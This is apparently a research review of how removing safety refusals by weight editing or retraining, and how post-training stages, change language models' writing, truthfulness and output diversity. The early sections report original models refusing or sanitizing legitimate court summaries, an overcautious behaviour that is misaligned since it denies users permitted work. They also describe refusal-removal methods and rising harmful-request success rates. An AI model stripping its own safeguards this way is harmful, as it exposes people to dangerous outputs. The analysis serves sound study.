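General damage to the models is unlikely to be the cause. All four produced correctly formatted answers every time, and the edited Qwen followed the detailed instructions as well as the original did. The edited Gemma did slightly worse than its original, with 85 per cent of its answers including a concrete price or level that would change its conclusion, compared with 95 per cent before.

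### Whether the edit released something

Fafuła objects to explaining such changes as disinhibition, because the original models had answered every request, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Many users would give that explanation, reasoning that safety training makes a model timid and that removing the refusals lets it speak freely.

The confidence scores are more direct evidence against the idea that the edit lifted a general restraint, which should have raised the scores of both models. Qwen's scores rose, but Gemma's fell slightly, and the share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or lower rose from 16 to 30 per cent. The confidence intervals for the two models don't overlap.

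The opposite changes in confidence between models could easily be a side effect of the edit. Blocking one direction also removes part of any trait whose direction overlaps with it. If the confidence direction partly aligns with the refusal direction in one model and partly opposes it in another, the edit will lower confidence in the first and raise it in the second. Fafuła suggests measuring this overlap but has not yet done so.

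The results don't entirely rule out disinhibition. Gemma's average confidence fell by less than one hundredth, which is weak evidence against it, and safety training might have restrained the two models in different ways. But a theory that allows a change in either direction can't be used to predict what a particular edit will do.

The comparison also lacked a third version of each model with an unrelated direction removed. That version would have shown whether the optimism comes from losing refusals in particular or from any change to the weights.

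Fafuła, an independent researcher working alone, tested a financial task in Polish with one persona and one maker's edits, so the figures can't safely be applied to short stories. Fafuła also notes that the optimism may be part of a general shift towards positivity or agreeableness. Such a shift could be unwelcome in fiction, where users remove refusals partly because they already find assistant models too nice.

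### Two errors in the software

Only the drop in uncertainty words from Fafuła's pilot study remained when the comparison used uncompressed weights, and the edited Gemma gave lower confidence scores than the original. The pilot had reported a more striking result, that editing removed a model's doubt, but it compared original and edited models that had been compressed with different software.

The main study's second problem was that the edited Gemma came with an outdated chat template, which wrapped the system prompt in stray brackets and turned its line breaks into visible codes. Fafuła found the error by checking the exact text that reached each model against the recorded token counts, then discarded the run and repeated all 5,400 decisions with the original model's template.

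A writer at home could easily make either mistake. Of the originals and redistributions that 10a Labs counted, about 70 per cent are redistributions, and most of those are compressed. Few people compare token counts before deciding that an uncensored model writes better. A change of template alone can alter how varied a model's stories are, so an apparent gain in creativity may have nothing to do with removing refusals.

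### Accounts of violent crime

The closest thing to a test on dark material comes from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which runs language models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries. Its criminal cases describe violence and sexual offences in detail. For *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) turned 100 of the most severe passages from public rulings into 5,200 requests in four languages. They tested five models on these requests, then edited one, Llama 3.3 70B, to remove its refusals.

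| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Refused court requests | 6.8% | 0% |
| Replies with an added warning | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Summaries judged sanitized | 12.3% | 3.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| Instruction-following (IFEval) | 92.0 | 92.5 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 71.5 | 64.4 |
| Success of harmful requests (HarmBench) | 14.5% | 55.5% |

A sanitized summary leaves out or softens explicit details more than shortening requires. This row interests a novelist most because it measures softening in replies that were not refusals, but it is also the least reliable. Three language models that served as judges agreed only moderately on what counted as sanitized, and the figures come from one of them. The original and edited models also wrote summaries of different lengths, which affects how much they leave out. But Wuhrmann and colleagues read some of the summaries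 themselves and found that the original sometimes dropped crucial details of the offence that the edited model kept.

If that holds up, removing refusals also changed the model's other behavior, in a way that users would welcome. The edited model answered requests that the original refused, and apparently also wrote fuller answers to some that the original had accepted, as if the original had been partly refusing those too.

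The loss of truthfulness is less welcome. TruthfulQA measures truthfulness with questions that people often answer by repeating popular misconceptions. Knowledge scores barely changed, so the edited model had probably not forgotten the facts. It may have become less likely to challenge a false assumption, which would fit the drop in uncertainty words that Fafuła found, but neither study tested that link.

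Harmful requests succeeded nearly four times as often after refusals were removed. In another refusal-removed version of the same Llama model, which anyone can download, they succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time, so refusal-removed versions of the same model can differ widely. The court keeps its edited model behind access controls, and Wuhrmann and colleagues did not release the weights.

They also tried a milder remedy on a sample of 500 requests, half of which had earlier drawn a refusal or a warning. A system prompt that only identified the model as an assistant at the court roughly halved refusals. A much longer prompt that explicitly permitted the model to reproduce disturbing material mainly reduced warnings and only moderately reduced refusals. A writer who meets occasional refusals might get much of the benefit from one sentence of context, without editing the model.

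### Retraining does more damage

Wuhrmann and Fafuła both studied models with edited weights. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, compared editing with retraining on the same six models, three of them ordinary assistants and three that reason before they answer.

| Average change from the original | After retraining | After editing |
|---|---|---|
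| General ability, seven tests | −13.4% | −2.2% |
| Errors on TruthfulQA | +8.9 points | +3.6 points |
| Summaries that contradict their source | +41.2 points | −1.7 points |

Editing raised the error rate on TruthfulQA in all six models, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Counting the court study, the increase appeared in all seven models, and it is probably the best-supported side effect.

The averages combine some very different results. Editing reduced general ability by at most 0.6 per cent in the three ordinary assistants, but by more than 5 per cent in two of the reasoning models. Retraining hurt instruction-following badly in most cases. One Llama model's score fell from 79.9 to 30.9 after retraining, while the edited version scored 80.3.

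Halloran's training data may have caused much of this. It consisted mainly of book passages for the model to complete, with a small share of harmful examples. Five rounds of training on book passages could make any assistant worse at following instructions, even without the harmful examples. The result therefore doesn't show that every retrained uncensored model is impaired. Retraining on a large set of good assistant answers might impair a model far less.

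Retraining a model to remove refusals also trains it to imitate new text, which can make its prose better or worse. If a model writes livelier villains after being retrained on compliant role-play, the improvement may come from the role-play text rather than the loss of refusals.

### Refusals that can return

Retraining a model to ignore safety rules doesn't necessarily stop it from giving safe replies. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) studied four models from Dolphin, a popular family whose makers retrain them in this way. The four still responded safely to between 23.5 and 65.8 per cent of a set of 550 harmful instructions.

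Abu Shairah and colleagues wanted to strengthen the models' refusal direction, the reverse of the edit that removes refusals. At first they found little to strengthen. In the one model whose activations they plotted, harmful and harmless requests produced overlapping patterns. When they added a system prompt telling the model to reject harmful requests, the two patterns moved apart. The instruction brought out a distinction that the model could still make but normally didn't act on.

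They measured the direction while the prompt was present, strengthened it in the weights and took the prompt away again.

| Dolphin model | Safe replies before | After, direction found with the safety prompt | After, direction found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 65.8% | 100.0% | 88.9% |
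| Mistral, 24 billion | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |

The models still answered at least 99.4 per cent of harmless requests. Without the safety prompt, the method backfired in three of the four models, which suggests that the prompt supplied most of the usable signal. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, perhaps because its retraining had left more of the original refusal behaviour in place.

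The percentages describe models with altered weights and no system prompt, so they don't measure how often an instruction alone would make a Dolphin model refuse. They do suggest that such a model keeps much of what it needs to refuse. A cautious system prompt can therefore make an uncensored model decline requests again, and the prompt is worth checking before the weights when the model refuses unexpectedly.

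### Knowledge that was never there

Removing a model's refusals, whether by retraining it or editing it directly, does not supply information that the developer left out of the training text, such as the biosecurity material that OpenAI filtered out for gpt-oss. Someone would have to teach it to the model.

Fiction probably works similarly. If a developer left violent novels out of the training text, an uncensored version of the model would still have been trained on few examples of their style. It could put a murder scene together from news reports, history and milder fiction, but the scene might well be flat. A user who saw only that scene couldn't tell whether the model was still toning down the violence or lacked the training to write it better.

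### Stories before and after

No published study appears to have compared a model's responses to the same story requests before and after its refusals were removed. Claims that removal improves creative writing therefore rest on users' impressions, and the models they compared may also have differed in compression, template or training data.

The results on court summaries make it plausible that an edited model would leave more of the violence in a story. But writing a story requires inventing events rather than taking them from a source, and making a stabbing frightening is much harder than including it. These studies provide no evidence about deceit or selfishness, the traits that assistant models had the most trouble giving their villains.

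Edited models may also be wordier. Fafuła's wrote slightly longer confessions, and a member of the Swiss court's technical staff who informally tried the edited Llama thought it was wordier.

The only evidence on variety is weak. When Fafuła repeated each stock decision five times, the edited models were about as consistent as the originals, with 91 to 95 per cent agreement across repeats in all four versions. Choosing between up and down is far simpler than writing a plot, but if removing refusals made a model less predictable in general, the repeated decisions might have shown some sign of it.

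## How base models and assistant models differ as writers

Removing a model's refusals leaves most of its post-training in place. To see how post-training as a whole changes a model's writing, researchers compare an assistant model with the base model it was trained from.

In these comparisons, base models usually write less predictable text than assistant models, and their grammar and vocabulary are closer to those of human prose. But readers tend to prefer what the assistant models write. Which type of model is more creative depends heavily on how a researcher defines creativity.

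### Random numbers and games

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) first asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10, a task with no literary content, and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. All the models came from Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's assistant version (Llama-Instruct), and three Tülu 3 versions, taken after SFT, after DPO and after the complete training recipe.

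A fair process would produce each of the eleven numbers about 9 per cent of the time. The base model came fairly close, although 7 was its most common answer. The assistants gave 7 far more often, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. People also favour 7 when they try to pick a number at random, so the base model may have learned the preference from human text, and post-training may then have exaggerated it.

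West and Potts raised the temperature for the smaller assistants until their next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's, but their valid answers were still less evenly distributed. Much of the extra randomness went to tokens that weren't valid answers.

They also asked the models for ten random numbers in a row. A random sequence of ten contains $11(1 - (10/11)^{10})$ different numbers on average, or about 6.8, and so about three repeats. The most common number of repeats was three for the base models and zero for every assistant. The assistants avoided repeating numbers, so their sequences looked well mixed but were not random.

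Being predictable is a disadvantage in games such as rock paper scissors. West and Potts had the models play against a program that saw the probability they gave each move and chose the best reply. The larger base model's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 15 percentage points, while the gap for the larger assistants ranged from 21 to 50 points. The assistants also became more predictable after a win or a tie.

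Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, had found a similar narrowing in text from a small Llama 2 model. The base model invented customers aged from under 10 to nearly 70, while the assistant's were all between 28 and 35. About 80 per cent of the base model's customers were men and nearly all of the assistant's were women, so the base model didn't represent the public accurately either, despite its greater variety. When Mohammadi had each model continue the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times, the average similarity between continuations was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the assistant. The assistant's continuations fell into about four basic versions of the computer scientist's life, and it tended to return to one of them even after Mohammadi altered the opening to steer it elsewhere.

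### Four-line poems

To test creative writing, West and Potts asked the 70-billion-parameter models for four-line poems until each had produced 20 of the right length. They then held contests on four topics: coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Each contest had 15 poems, five chosen at random from each of the base model, Llama-Instruct and the complete Tülu 3. Crowd workers compared two poems at a time and, depending on the contest, chose the more original, the more pleasant or the one they preferred. The three questions and four topics made 12 contests of 60 comparisons each, 720 in all.

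| Model | Wins for originality | Wins for pleasantness | Wins for preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu 3, complete | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A poem's preference rank was barely correlated with its originality rank (−0.08) and modestly correlated with its pleasantness rank (0.34). The base model's poems had the worst median preference rank, 10.5 out of 15, even though one of them won a preference contest.

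Among the coffee poems, the base model's winner for originality opens "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine, / Dance through my receptors within," while Llama-Instruct's winner for pleasantness opens "Rich aroma fills the air / As morning dawns, with coffee's care." Three of Llama-Instruct's five coffee poems have that first line, and the other two begin "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". All five of its sleep poems start with the word "Softly". The base model's ten poems on coffee and sleep all open differently.

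If the three models had been equally likely to win, the base model would have had a 1 in 81 chance of winning all four originality contests, so its lead in originality is probably real, at least for short poems by these models. The models won one, one and two of the preference contests, which is far too close to rank them.

The individual rankings are also uncertain, because each poem was in only eight comparisons on average and people disagree about originality. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, three people rated 100 pieces of writing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.036 on originality and 0.232 on craft, which is still low.

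Another problem is that the judges compared each poem only with others in the same contest. Ten of the fifteen poems came from assistants with similar styles, so a poem in almost any other style would have stood out. The base model's winning poem about sleep begins "Sweet sleep, how soothing is thy receding power", which sounds like a minor Romantic poet. The poem would seem much less original in an anthology of nineteenth-century verse.

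West and Potts also discarded poems of the wrong length, so the contests don't show how many failed attempts a user of the base model would have to read. They prompted the assistant models with chat templates, which reduce variety on their own, so the weights may not account for the whole difference.

### Grammar and vocabulary

In a larger study, *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues compared both kinds of model with human writers. They collected 12,000 English texts, including fiction, news, academic writing, blogs, scripts and speech transcripts. They gave models about 500 words of each text, had them write the next 500 in the same style, and compared the results with the human author's next words. After they removed texts for which any model had refused or given an unusable answer, 8,290 remained.

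Reinhart and colleagues measured 66 features of grammar and rhetoric. The Llama 3 base models used most of them about as often as people did, while the assistant models differed much more from people. GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". It also used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", at about twice the human rate. The Llama assistant models also overused both, but to a lesser degree. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

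Vocabulary showed a similar pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people and "tapestry" 155 times as often, with "tapestry" appearing in 23 per cent of its texts. Llama 3 70B Instruct favoured "unease" and "palpable". Assistants also used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people, which could matter to anyone writing realistic dialogue. The base models' most overused words were mostly names, partly because these models sometimes got stuck repeating a word. The smaller base model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in one text.

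Many of the words that assistant models use especially often are unremarkable in a novel. Reinhart and colleagues object mainly that assistants also use them in news stories and academic papers, where a human writer would change register. In fiction, the same failure to change register could make very different characters, such as a bartender and a bishop, sound alike.

The test favours base models because they learned to continue text, whereas an assistant has to treat the passage as part of a request. A base model might do much worse with only a title or a one-line idea. Reinhart and colleagues also had no access to a base version of GPT-4o, so the evidence that post-training causes these habits comes only from Llama.

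Other work mostly agrees. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a Llama 3.1 base model came closest to human writing overall. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that newer assistants wrote news with less varied grammar and vocabulary than either people or earlier base models. Because the assistants were newer and some came from different model families, post-training isn't the only possible cause.

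### Plots that converge

A model can match human grammar and still tell the same story every time. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* measured plot similarity by determining which of two stories was closer to a third in theme, events and outcome, ignoring names, setting and prose style. Ten models and members of an online writing forum wrote the stories from the same 44 prompts.

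Two people judged each of 100 such sets and agreed on 86 per cent. For the full comparison, a language model summarized each story's theme, events and outcome, and an embedding model measured how similar the summaries were. The results matched the human judgments 82 per cent of the time.

If models had no typical plots, then when the third story and one of the other two were by the same model, the method would pick that model's story about half the time. For most of the finished assistants, it picked that story 80 to 90 per cent of the time. When the third story and one of the other two were by people, it picked the human story only 30.8 per cent of the time, which means a person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's story on the same prompt.

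If human stories are points scattered around a centre, with an average squared distance of $\sigma^2$ from it, then the average squared distance between two independent stories is $2\sigma^2$. A story at the centre is therefore usually closer to a given human story than another human story is. The study concludes that the strongest models converge on a "mean" narrative of this kind, which resembles individual human stories but lacks the differences between them.

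Model size seems to matter, but the evidence is indirect. In a second comparison, GPT-5 judged whether a human story's plot was closer to that of another human story or a model's story, and only its most confident decisions counted. It picked the other human story 6.8 per cent of the time when the alternative came from a leading model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, 21.6 per cent when it came from a model with around 30 billion weights, and 50.0 per cent when it came from a version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion. The smallest models' plots were apparently so unlike human ones that they were no closer to a human story than another human story was. But the leading models also differ from Olmo in their training text and post-training, so size may not be the cause.

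The study compared three post-trained versions of Olmo 3, taken after SFT, after DPO and after RL. The SFT version had the least repetitive plots of any model tested, and the two later versions were more repetitive. The researchers left out the base model because it did not write coherent stories or keep to the word limit, so the results do not show how an assistant's plots compare with those of its base model. The base model's failure is also evidence of how poorly a small base model can handle an ordinary story request.

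The researchers also changed the sampling settings. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 cut the SFT version's preference for its own plots from 99.2 to 76.9 per cent but, as with the number 7, had little effect on the DPO and RL versions. Changing the limits on token choice had no consistent effect, nor did letting models reason before they wrote.

### Writing with a model's help

Many writers use a model for suggestions rather than whole stories. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compared GPT-3, a base model, with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model tuned on human feedback. Thirty-eight hired writers produced 300 short opinion essays on ten topics, a third of them alone, a third with GPT-3 and a third with InstructGPT. When working with a model, writers could press a key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them.

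Essays on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.154 when people wrote alone, 0.158 when they wrote with GPT-3 and 0.166 when they wrote with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. It was small, at about 8 per cent, but the model had written only around a third of each essay.

InstructGPT's suggestions seem to have been the cause. Its five continuations were more alike than GPT-3's, with an average similarity of 0.20 compared with 0.11. The sentences people wrote themselves were just as varied with either model, so the writers had not started to imitate the assistant.

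Writers accepted about 71 per cent of GPT-3's suggestions and 70 per cent of InstructGPT's. The base model's greater variety did not obviously make it less useful, probably because the writer had already set the subject and could reject a bad continuation. The experiment involved essays, and its models are now very old, but base models should also work well this way in fiction, since a novelist with half a chapter written can give the model plenty of text to continue.

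### Rare, varied or well liked

Psychologists usually define a creative work as one that is both new and appropriate, meaning that it makes sense and suits its context. Base models tend to do better on novelty and assistant models on appropriateness, so a study's results depend on how it measures and combines the two.

A common way to measure novelty is to count the word sequences in a text that are rare or absent in a huge collection of other writing. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this measure by having 26 professional writers closely read passages of fiction by people and models and judge individual phrases. When the writers judged phrases from the quarter with the rarest wording, they rated them not creative about 91 per cent of the time.

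GPT-5 wrote of "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a rare phrase that made no sense in its context. A human author's line, "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", used ordinary word sequences but won praise as a vivid metaphor. Rarer phrases were less likely to fit their context in text from open models, but not in human text. Counting rare phrases would therefore reward a model for some of its mistakes.

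Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, tried to avoid this by combining originality with quality. If $o$ is the share of an output's word sequences that never appear in the model's training text, and $q$ is a quality score from 0 to 1, their novelty score is

$$N = \frac{2oq}{o+q}$$

This average is low when either originality or quality is low. An output with 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for quality scores 0.18, while one with 0.5 for both scores 0.5.

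Padmakumar and colleagues asked an older Olmo model and its assistant version for single lines of poetry. Measured on six-word sequences, average novelty was 0.32 for the base model, 0.67 for the assistant and 0.44 for the human lines. The assistant led in both originality and quality. This contradicts earlier work in which a measure called the Creativity Index fell after training on human feedback. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the comparison text may explain the difference, since the earlier work searched a large collection of web pages and they searched the model's own training data. Their result comes from one pair of models. The task also resembled the assistant's training, while the base model had only five examples to learn from.

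The same problem arises with output diversity. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, compared base models from two Llama generations with assistants built on them, using 100 story prompts. A language model judged the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. For two stories with qualities $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $s$, their measure of useful difference is

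$$d = q_1 q_2 (1 - s)$$

Base models were 4.58 standard deviations more diverse than assistants that had gone through preference training or RL when the quality terms were excluded, but the assistants were 1.53 standard deviations more diverse when those terms were included.

The formula counts the quality of both stories, so doubling their quality quadruples the score. If a base model's stories have a quality of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.3, their useful difference is 0.112. An assistant whose stories have a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.7 scores 0.192, although its plots differ less than half as much. Counting quality only once would give 0.28 for the base model and 0.24 for the assistant, which reverses the order.

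| What counts as creative | Study | Which kind of model leads |
|---|---|---|
| Variety, whatever the quality | Shypula and colleagues | Base |
| Variety multiplied by quality | Shypula and colleagues | Assistant |
| New wording combined with quality | Padmakumar and colleagues | Assistant |
| The most original of 15 poems | West and Potts | Base, in all four contests |
| The best-liked of 15 poems | West and Potts | Assistants, in three of four contests |

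Researchers must also choose whether to judge a model by its average output or its best. West and Potts used contests because people usually judge art by its best examples, and this can favour an uneven writer. Suppose an assistant's stories average 60 points out of 100 with a standard deviation of 5, while a base model's average 50 with a standard deviation of 15. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five stories will average about 66 for the assistant and 67 for the base model. With twenty stories each, the figures are 69 and 78. The assistant is the better choice for someone who wants one story, but a reader willing to pick the best of twenty would do better with the base model.

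Real models may not differ in this way. Padmakumar and colleagues also reported the novelty of each model's best tenth of outputs on three tasks: story endings, lines of poetry and inventive uses of tools. When they measured novelty with six-word sequences, the assistant still led on all three, but by much less than on average. Its lead in poetry, for example, fell from 0.35 to 0.07. Part of that drop may be a ceiling effect, since the score can't exceed 1 and both models' best lines of poetry scored close to 0.9 or higher.

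## Which training stages narrow stories and what restores variety

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant shows the total effect of post-training but not which stage caused it. Most developers publish only the finished assistant, or the assistant and the base model. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes checkpoints, or saved versions, of its Olmo models after SFT, after DPO and after RL. These checkpoints have the same size, design and pretraining, so a difference between one and the next should come from the training in between. The institute also publishes the training data, so researchers can search it for text that might have taught a model a habit.

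### Stories continued by four versions of Olmo

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four Olmo checkpoints with 32 billion parameters (base, SFT, DPO and RLVR) on human stories from three collections. *The New Yorker* supplied 3,023 professionally edited stories published between 1945 and 2019. Tell Me a Story supplied 230, written from prompts by 28 recruited writers who revised their drafts in workshops. StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish, supplied 100. The researchers cut each story off at 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent of its length, had each checkpoint write five continuations from each point, and compared these with what the author had written.

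They first measured how evenly a story moves from one subject to another. An embedding model gave every sentence a position, and the distance between neighbouring sentences counted as a jump. If the jumps in a continuation have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its unevenness is

$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Jumps of 1, 1, 1 and 3 have an unevenness of 0.58. Four jumps of 1.5 have the same average but an unevenness of 0. A story that stays in one kitchen for a page and then cuts to a funeral ten years later will score higher than one that changes the subject slightly in every sentence.

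A second embedding model, built to respond to style and not content, measured how far each model's stories were from human ones as a group, and how much the stories varied among themselves. These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Shortfall from human | – | 8.0% | 15.1% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
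| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Variance of style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The final model's jumps between subjects were slightly larger on average than people's, but they were more alike.

DPO most clearly reduces variety, which fell sharply from SFT to DPO even though the prompt format stayed the same. Variety also fell from base to SFT, but the format changed at that step because the base model received only the bare story, while the others received a chat template and an instruction to continue. Templates alone make stories more alike, so that drop reflects both the training and the format. RLVR, which followed DPO, changed variety very little.

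### The base model is not a human baseline either

The base model's style varied six times as much from story to story as that of the human authors. Li and colleagues describe it as writing in too many directions at once. Its emotions were also unlike those of human fiction. A classifier gave each sentence in the *New Yorker* continuations one emotional label, with approximately these results:

| Share of sentences | Base | Human | RLVR |
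|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 47% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 33% | 21% | 13% |
| Neutral | 13% | 29% | 45% |

Li and colleagues suspect that the base model learned to favor conflict from emotionally charged genres common on the web. Sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after SFT, so post-training did not reduce every emotion.

Post-training could reasonably be seen as good editing, since editors cut melodrama and make a style consistent, and the base model had plenty of melodrama. Li and colleagues argue that it overshoots, leaving emotion further below the human level than the base model was above it. Their figures show an overshoot, but they don't show that the final model is further from the human level. Conflict was 27 percentage points too common in the base model and 12.5 points too rare after RLVR. Surprise and curiosity went from 12 points too many to 8 too few,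 and neutral sentences were about 16 points off both times.

Their checks on other model families weaken this reply further. In a Qwen2.5 model, conflict, surprise and curiosity together fell from 67.6 per cent of sentences in the base version to 38.9 per cent in the assistant version, close to the 41 per cent in human *New Yorker* stories. The assistant versions of a Llama and a Gemma model were lower, at 35.3 and 32.8 per cent, but still closer to the human figure than their base versions were.

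Their other reply is stronger. The final model's continuations differed most from the *New Yorker* stories, which professional editors had worked on. The model also wrote much the same way whatever it was continuing, whereas a good editor would hardly make a *New Yorker* story and an amateur's story on StoryStar sound the same. The largest difference in style between two human collections was 0.61 on the scale used in the first table, compared with 0.01 between the RLVR model's continuations of them. The share of conflict, surprise and curiosity differed by up to 17.8 points between human collections and up to 3.3 points between the model's versions.

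When Li and colleagues compared only the five continuations of a single opening, the variance in style fell to 83 per cent of the base model's after SFT and to about 40 per cent after DPO and RLVR. This convergence therefore isn't just the result of comparing one model with many authors.

The researchers did not ask readers whether the flatter stories were worse, and they make no claim about quality. Their embedding models were trained mostly on web prose, which may exaggerate the measured distance to literary fiction. But the given opening fixes much of the tone and subject, so the effect may be larger in stories written without one.

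### The data matter as well as the method

Karouzos and colleagues compared three training lines that start from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. The Think line trains the model to write out its reasoning before answering, and its SFT data consist of about 2.3 million examples from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line trains the model to answer directly. It starts from the Think model after SFT and adds SFT on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources. RL-Zero applies RL to the base model without SFT or DPO.

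The table shows how much of the base model's output diversity, measured as mean pairwise distance, each stage removed or added on average across 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | only stage | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think model's loss of diversity happened during SFT, which left little for DPO to remove. The Instruct model started from the narrowed Think weights, and this second round of SFT recovered a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity. Its SFT figure therefore reflects a partial recovery rather than a smaller loss. DPO then removed much of the recovered diversity.

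No single stage always causes the narrowing. SFT on examples from two closely related teachers can narrow a model severely, and SFT on a wider mixture can broaden it again. Both model lines still ended with nearly the same variety, so Karouzos and colleagues think more varied SFT data may delay the loss without preventing it. They did not vary the data alone, however, and retraining an already narrowed model may have its own effects.

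Post-training reduced the diversity of stories by about 63 per cent, close to the average for all 15 tasks. Out of sixteen stories, the number that were effectively different fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. When a language model compared the finished assistants' stories with the base model's, it preferred the assistants' stories more than 97 per cent of the time.

The win rate probably overstates the assistants' advantage, because a base model given only a story idea may write something other than a story, which is easy to beat. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled every model at temperature 0.6 rather than the 1.0 that the base model's developers recommend, which probably made the base model's stories less varied.

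A reader who looks only at the wording could miss the loss of variety. In the Think line, a measure of how many different word sequences the stories contain rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished model, even as the stories grew closer in meaning.

### Turning off the reasoning

If the visible reasoning takes every story through the same planning steps, a model that skips the reasoning might write more varied stories. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each Think model's reply with an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to the answer.

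On nearly every task, variety did not return when the reasoning section was left empty. Stories were a small exception, as their mean distance rose by 0.046, about a seventh of what the model had lost since the base stage. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the reasoning supplies a loose narrative template. Most of the narrowing remained without the reasoning, so SFT must have changed which answers the weights make likely as well as the reasoning before them. The test is imperfect because an empty reasoning section is an unfamiliar input for these models, but the Instruct line, which writes no reasoning, had narrowed just as much.

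### What RL does without the other stages

RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories, but it won only about half of its comparisons with the base model, so its stories were no better. RL changed the stories little because its rewards were for things like mathematics, code and following instructions, and none was for fiction.

RL can narrow output on the tasks it rewards. The RL-Zero models trained on code kept 90 per cent of the base model's diversity on code tasks, while the one trained on general rewards kept all of it. In the Instruct line, RL removed 37 per cent of the base model's diversity on school mathematics problems, where the reward favours one dominant method. The RL-Zero models write fiction roughly as the base model does, but RL with a reward for good stories could well narrow fiction too, depending on how varied the judges' idea of a good story is.

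### Annotators' taste for familiar text

Preference training depends on judges, and one proposed cause of narrowing is that the judges like what they already know. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, cite psychological research in which people rate familiar and easily processed text more highly. Apart from random noise, they treat the score of an answer $y$ as its real quality plus a term for familiarity:

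$$\text{score}(y) = q(y) + \alpha \log b(y)$$

Here $q(y)$ is how good the answer really is, and $b(y)$ is the base model's probability for it, which stands in for familiarity. If $\alpha$ is above zero, the more familiar of two equally good answers gets the higher score.

The estimate of $\alpha$ comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer with the higher probability under a base model. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

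The usual form of preference training maximizes the score minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. With the score above, the best possible result makes an answer's probability proportional to

$$b(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

The second factor is the same for equally good answers, so only the power $1+\alpha/\beta$ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model would choose among three equally good murder plots with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the power is 2 and the probabilities become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. If $\beta$ is a quarter of $\alpha$, the power is 5 and the first plot's probability rises to 97 per cent. A slight preference for familiar text can therefore nearly eliminate two plots that judges consider just as good.

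The derivation is sound, but the evidence for its first assumption comes from general answers, not fiction. When two answers are equally correct, raters may prefer the more predictable one because it is clearer, which isn't necessarily bias. The theory also covers only preference training, so it can't explain the Think line's large loss of variety at SFT.

### What a different request can recover

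Zhang and colleagues argue that the lost variety is still in the weights and that a different request can bring some of it back. Their method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several answers together with their probabilities. They tested it on poems by a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The base model scored 45.4 per cent on their diversity scale. With an ordinary request, diversity fell to 20.8 per cent after SFT and 10.8 per cent after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed around 30 per cent throughout, and after DPO it was about two thirds of the base model's.

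Ordinary requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," repeatedly produced one in which a woman named Elara has vanished from her side of the bed and a man named Liam searches the house. Verbalized sampling produced stories about an email from a friend who is moving to Patagonia, the death of the last star, and a disc jockey who collapses mid-song.

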